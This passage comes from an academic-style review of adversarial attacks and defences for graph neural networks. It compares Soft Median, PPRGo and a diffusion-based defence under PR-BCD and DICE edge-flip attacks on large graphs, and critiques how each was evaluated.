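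But a prediction can change long before the output becomes arbitrarily large. Suppose the three genuine scores are 3, 1 and $-1$. At a temperature of 0.5, the Soft Median gives 1. Adding two planted neighbours at $-4$ moves the median to $-1$ and the output to $-0.98$. This flips the prediction, and the plain average, at $-1$, does about as badly. Because planted neighbours can still move the median within the range of the genuine scores, the guarantee is most useful when the genuine neighbours agree.

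The Soft Median's measured benefit is also smaller than its breakdown point might suggest. When Geisler and colleagues attacked a GNN with a budget of 25% of the edges, the hidden features changed about 20% less with the Soft Median than with a weighted sum. They stress that a good breakdown point does not prove robustness to attack.

### One weighted step instead of several layers

A median of two or three inputs gives little protection, and many nodes have only one or two links. Geisler and colleagues therefore first replace the graph's links with personalised PageRank scores. Imagine a walker who starts at node $v$ and repeatedly either stops, with probability $\alpha$, or moves to a random neighbour. The score $\Pi_{vu}$ is the probability that the walker stops at $u$:

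$$\Pi = \alpha \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (1-\alpha)^k \left(D^{-1}A\right)^k,$$

where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of node degrees. With $\alpha = 0.15$, 61% of walks take three or more steps, so the scores draw on a wider area than a two-layer GCN. The program keeps the 64 highest scores for each node and treats them as weighted edges. A node with one link can then have dozens of inputs. This version of the defence, Soft Median GDC, would lose much of its robustness without the PageRank step, according to Geisler and colleagues.

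Soft Median GDC still passes messages through several layers over the whole graph. PPRGo, which Bojchevski and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses the same kind of scores to avoid this. An ordinary network $f$ first computes class scores from each node's own features. The prediction for node $v$ then takes a single weighted sum:

$$p_v = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}_k(v)} \Pi_{vu}\, f(x_u)\right),$$

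where $\mathcal{N}_k(v)$ contains the $k$ nodes with the highest scores for $v$. The program computes the PageRank scores once, before training.

Each prediction now depends on $k$ feature lists, however large the graph is. If $k$ is 64, a batch of 1,000 nodes from Products needs at most 64,000 lists, or about 26 MB. A three-layer GCN could need the features of 130,000 nodes for a single prediction. Soft Median PPRGo replaces the weighted sum with the weighted Soft Median. If memory runs short, it can use smaller batches.

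The simpler structure also makes a direct attack on one node practical. Changing the target's incoming links alters only one row of $D^{-1}A$, so the attacker can use the Sherman–Morrison formula to update the target's PageRank scores without inverting the whole matrix again, and can compute gradients through this update. On Papers100M, with 111 million nodes, each round of the attack took about 15 seconds and less than 3 GB of memory, with or without the Soft Median.

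### Results on Products and Papers100M

The global tests on Products were evasion attacks. PR-BCD, which searches random blocks of node pairs, computed the flips on an undefended GCN with known weights, and Geisler and colleagues then applied the same flips to the other models. Changing about 2% of the edges, or 1.2 million flips, brought the GCN's accuracy from 75% to below 60%, roughly the level of a network that ignores the edges. The table gives accuracy in percent at larger budgets:

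| Model | No attack | 5% of edges | 10% of edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 75.1 | 49.5 | 46.5 |
| PPRGo | 75.7 | 69.6 | 67.2 |
| Soft Median PPRGo | 74.9 | 71.6 | 69.5 |
| Soft Median GDC | 65.6 | 59.9 | 58.0 |

To fit Soft Median GDC into memory, Geisler and colleagues had to use fewer layers and hidden features, which probably explains much of its low clean accuracy. At the larger budget, Soft Median PPRGo loses only 5.4 points, and plain PPRGo, which has no defence, loses only 8.5, so nearly all of Soft Median PPRGo's advantage over the GCN seems to come from PPRGo itself.

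The local tests contradict that impression. In these tests, the attacker knew the model's weights and could change only the target's own incoming links. On Products, with a budget of half the target's links, the attack succeeded for about 90% of targets against plain PPRGo and 1% against Soft Median PPRGo. On Papers100M, with a budget of a quarter of the links, it succeeded for about 90% and 30%, respectively.

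Local and global budgets are not directly comparable, since changing half of one node's links alters its neighbourhood far more than changing 5% of all edges in the graph. Even so, a model that fails for 90% of targets under direct attack is fragile. PPRGo probably did well in the global test largely because the attacker chose the edge flips for a GCN.

The local results also rest on few nodes. For each test, Geisler and colleagues attacked 40 correctly classified nodes: the ten with the highest confidence, the ten with the lowest, and 20 chosen at random. Each target's budget had to allow at least one flip, so a budget of a quarter of a node's links excludes nodes with fewer than four links. They repeated most experiments with three random seeds, but not those on Papers100M. A success rate of 30% among 40 targets has a standard error of about 7 points, which is small compared with the 60-point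 gap but too large for finer comparisons.

Undefended models seem to be easier to attack on larger graphs. With a budget of a quarter of the target's links, the local attack against a GCN succeeded for 38% of targets on Cora ML and 92% on the larger arXiv graph. One likely reason is that the attacker has more nodes to choose from in a larger graph.

The adversarially trained GPRGNN of Gosch and colleagues did better than the Soft Median on Citeseer, a graph small enough for both approaches, but the GPRGNN also had the benefit of self-training.

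### Direct attacks that do not fit

A global attack aimed directly at Soft Median GDC has to compute how each flip changes the PageRank scores of all nodes. Geisler and colleagues knew of no efficient program that could do this and provide gradients, so they used the full matrix inverse. Computing the inverse takes time that grows with the cube of the number of nodes, and the result is dense even when the graph is sparse, so it takes as much memory as a full adjacency matrix.

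They therefore ran the direct global attack only on small graphs. On Cora ML with a budget of 10%, Soft Median GDC had an accuracy of 75.2% when PR-BCD chose its edge flips by attacking a GCN, and 69.0% when PR-BCD attacked Soft Median GDC directly. Its lead over an undefended GCN shrank from 10.7 points to 5.5. A direct attack with the greedy version of PR-BCD left its accuracy at 74.9%, so a test that used only the greedy attack would have missed most of the weakness.

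The accuracies on Products could be too high for the same reason, but the Cora ML figures can't be used to estimate reliably by how much. Local attacks can be direct even on Papers100M, but they do not measure how much damage an attacker could do to many nodes with one shared budget.

Robustness certificates would not depend on any particular attack, but computing them with randomised smoothing is slow. Geisler and colleagues computed them only for Cora ML and Citeseer, where the Soft Median improved certified robustness.

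### A diffusion model tested with DICE

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RGDM*, propose a defence that adds new nodes to a graph that somebody may already have attacked. It has four steps:

1. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each node's features and links into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs them. A learned filter drops links that look unreliable, and a penalty favours simple patterns in the compressed data.
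2. Train a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic examples, to produce such lists for a given class.
3. Decode the lists into labelled synthetic nodes with links to existing nodes.
4. Add these nodes to the graph and train an ordinary GNN on the result.

Adding 785 synthetic edges to Citeseer lowers the share of altered edges from 25% to 20.6%, but Wang and colleagues point out that the share falls only because the total grows, and all of the attacker's edges remain in the graph. They expect the benefit to come from the additional labelled nodes and their cleaner neighbourhoods.

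To reconstruct links, the decoder sorts the nodes into clusters, predicts which clusters a node has links to, and scores only the nodes in those clusters, which avoids scoring every possible neighbour of every node. On arXiv, this cut the autoencoder's training time from about 42 hours to 7.5. Generating 100,000 synthetic nodes would take about four more hours.

Wang and colleagues tested the defence on arXiv and on Reddit, a large social network. They used an improved form of DICE, the simple attack without gradients, because Metattack, Nettack and the PGD attack of Xu and colleagues do not scale to graphs of this size. The only baseline was a GCN. These are the accuracies in percent:

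| Graph | Share of edges changed | GCN | GCN with synthetic nodes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | None | 72.82 | 74.48 | 1.66 |
| arXiv | 10% | 62.25 | 64.50 | 2.25 |
| arXiv | 20% | 54.95 | 56.17 | 1.22 |
| Reddit | None | 93.52 | 95.44 | 1.92 |
| Reddit | 10% | 82.62 | 84.73 | 2.11 |
| Reddit | 20% | 74.53 | 75.99 | 1.46 |

The synthetic nodes improve accuracy about as much without an attack as with one. At the largest budget, the defended model loses 18.3 points of accuracy on arXiv and 19.5 on Reddit, slightly more than the plain GCN's 17.9 and 19.0. The defence makes the GCN more accurate in general, but these results do not show that it makes the GCN more resistant to edge flips.

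The filter in the first step seems to matter. Without it, the gain at the 20% budget falls to 0.35 points on arXiv and 0.47 on Reddit. But Wang and colleagues report this comparison only for attacked graphs, so the filter might help just as much on clean ones.

DICE is also a poor substitute for a stronger attack. Geisler and colleagues ran the ordinary version on arXiv alongside PR-BCD, with a budget of 10% of the edges:

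| Model | No attack | DICE | PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 70.6 | 67.1 | 23.5 |
| PPRGo | 69.9 | 66.2 | 50.7 |
| Soft Median PPRGo | 68.4 | 65.4 | 56.7 |
| Soft Median GDC | 66.6 | 62.9 | 42.0 |

Under DICE, the four models rank in the same order as they do by clean accuracy, with the undefended GCN first. Under PR-BCD, the GCN comes last by a wide margin. Part of that margin arises because the attacker chose the edge flips to target the GCN, but anyone who had tested these models with DICE alone would still have concluded that the defences were useless. In other cases, the same kind of test could make a useless defence look effective.

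The improved version is stronger. At a budget of 10%, the GCN of Wang and colleagues lost 10.6 points under it, compared with a loss of 3.5 under ordinary DICE in the earlier experiment. The loss under PR-BCD was 47.1. The set-ups differ, so this comparison is only approximate. A model that fails under DICE is certainly fragile, because the worst allowed graph must be at least as bad. Doing well shows only that the model can cope with careless damage, such as wrong links that nobody placed to mislead a particular model.

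A harder test was possible, since PR-BCD had already run on arXiv in 2021. PR-BCD is an evasion attack, but an attacker can also apply its edge flips before training. When Geisler and colleagues did this on arXiv, using their local attack with a budget of a quarter of the target's links, the attack still succeeded for 82% of targets against a GCN, compared with 92% when they applied the flips after training.

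The evidence for the diffusion defence is better on small graphs. Under Metattack with a 25% budget on Cora, the synthetic nodes raised a GCN's accuracy from 47.5% to 61.4%, eight times the gain without an attack. Wang and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks in which the attacker knew every part of the defence and could flip the synthetic nodes' edges too. Under these attacks, the defence raised the accuracy of SG-GSR, a strong existing method that repairs the graph's structure, by 1.7 to 3.9 points. The largest graph in these tests was PubMed.
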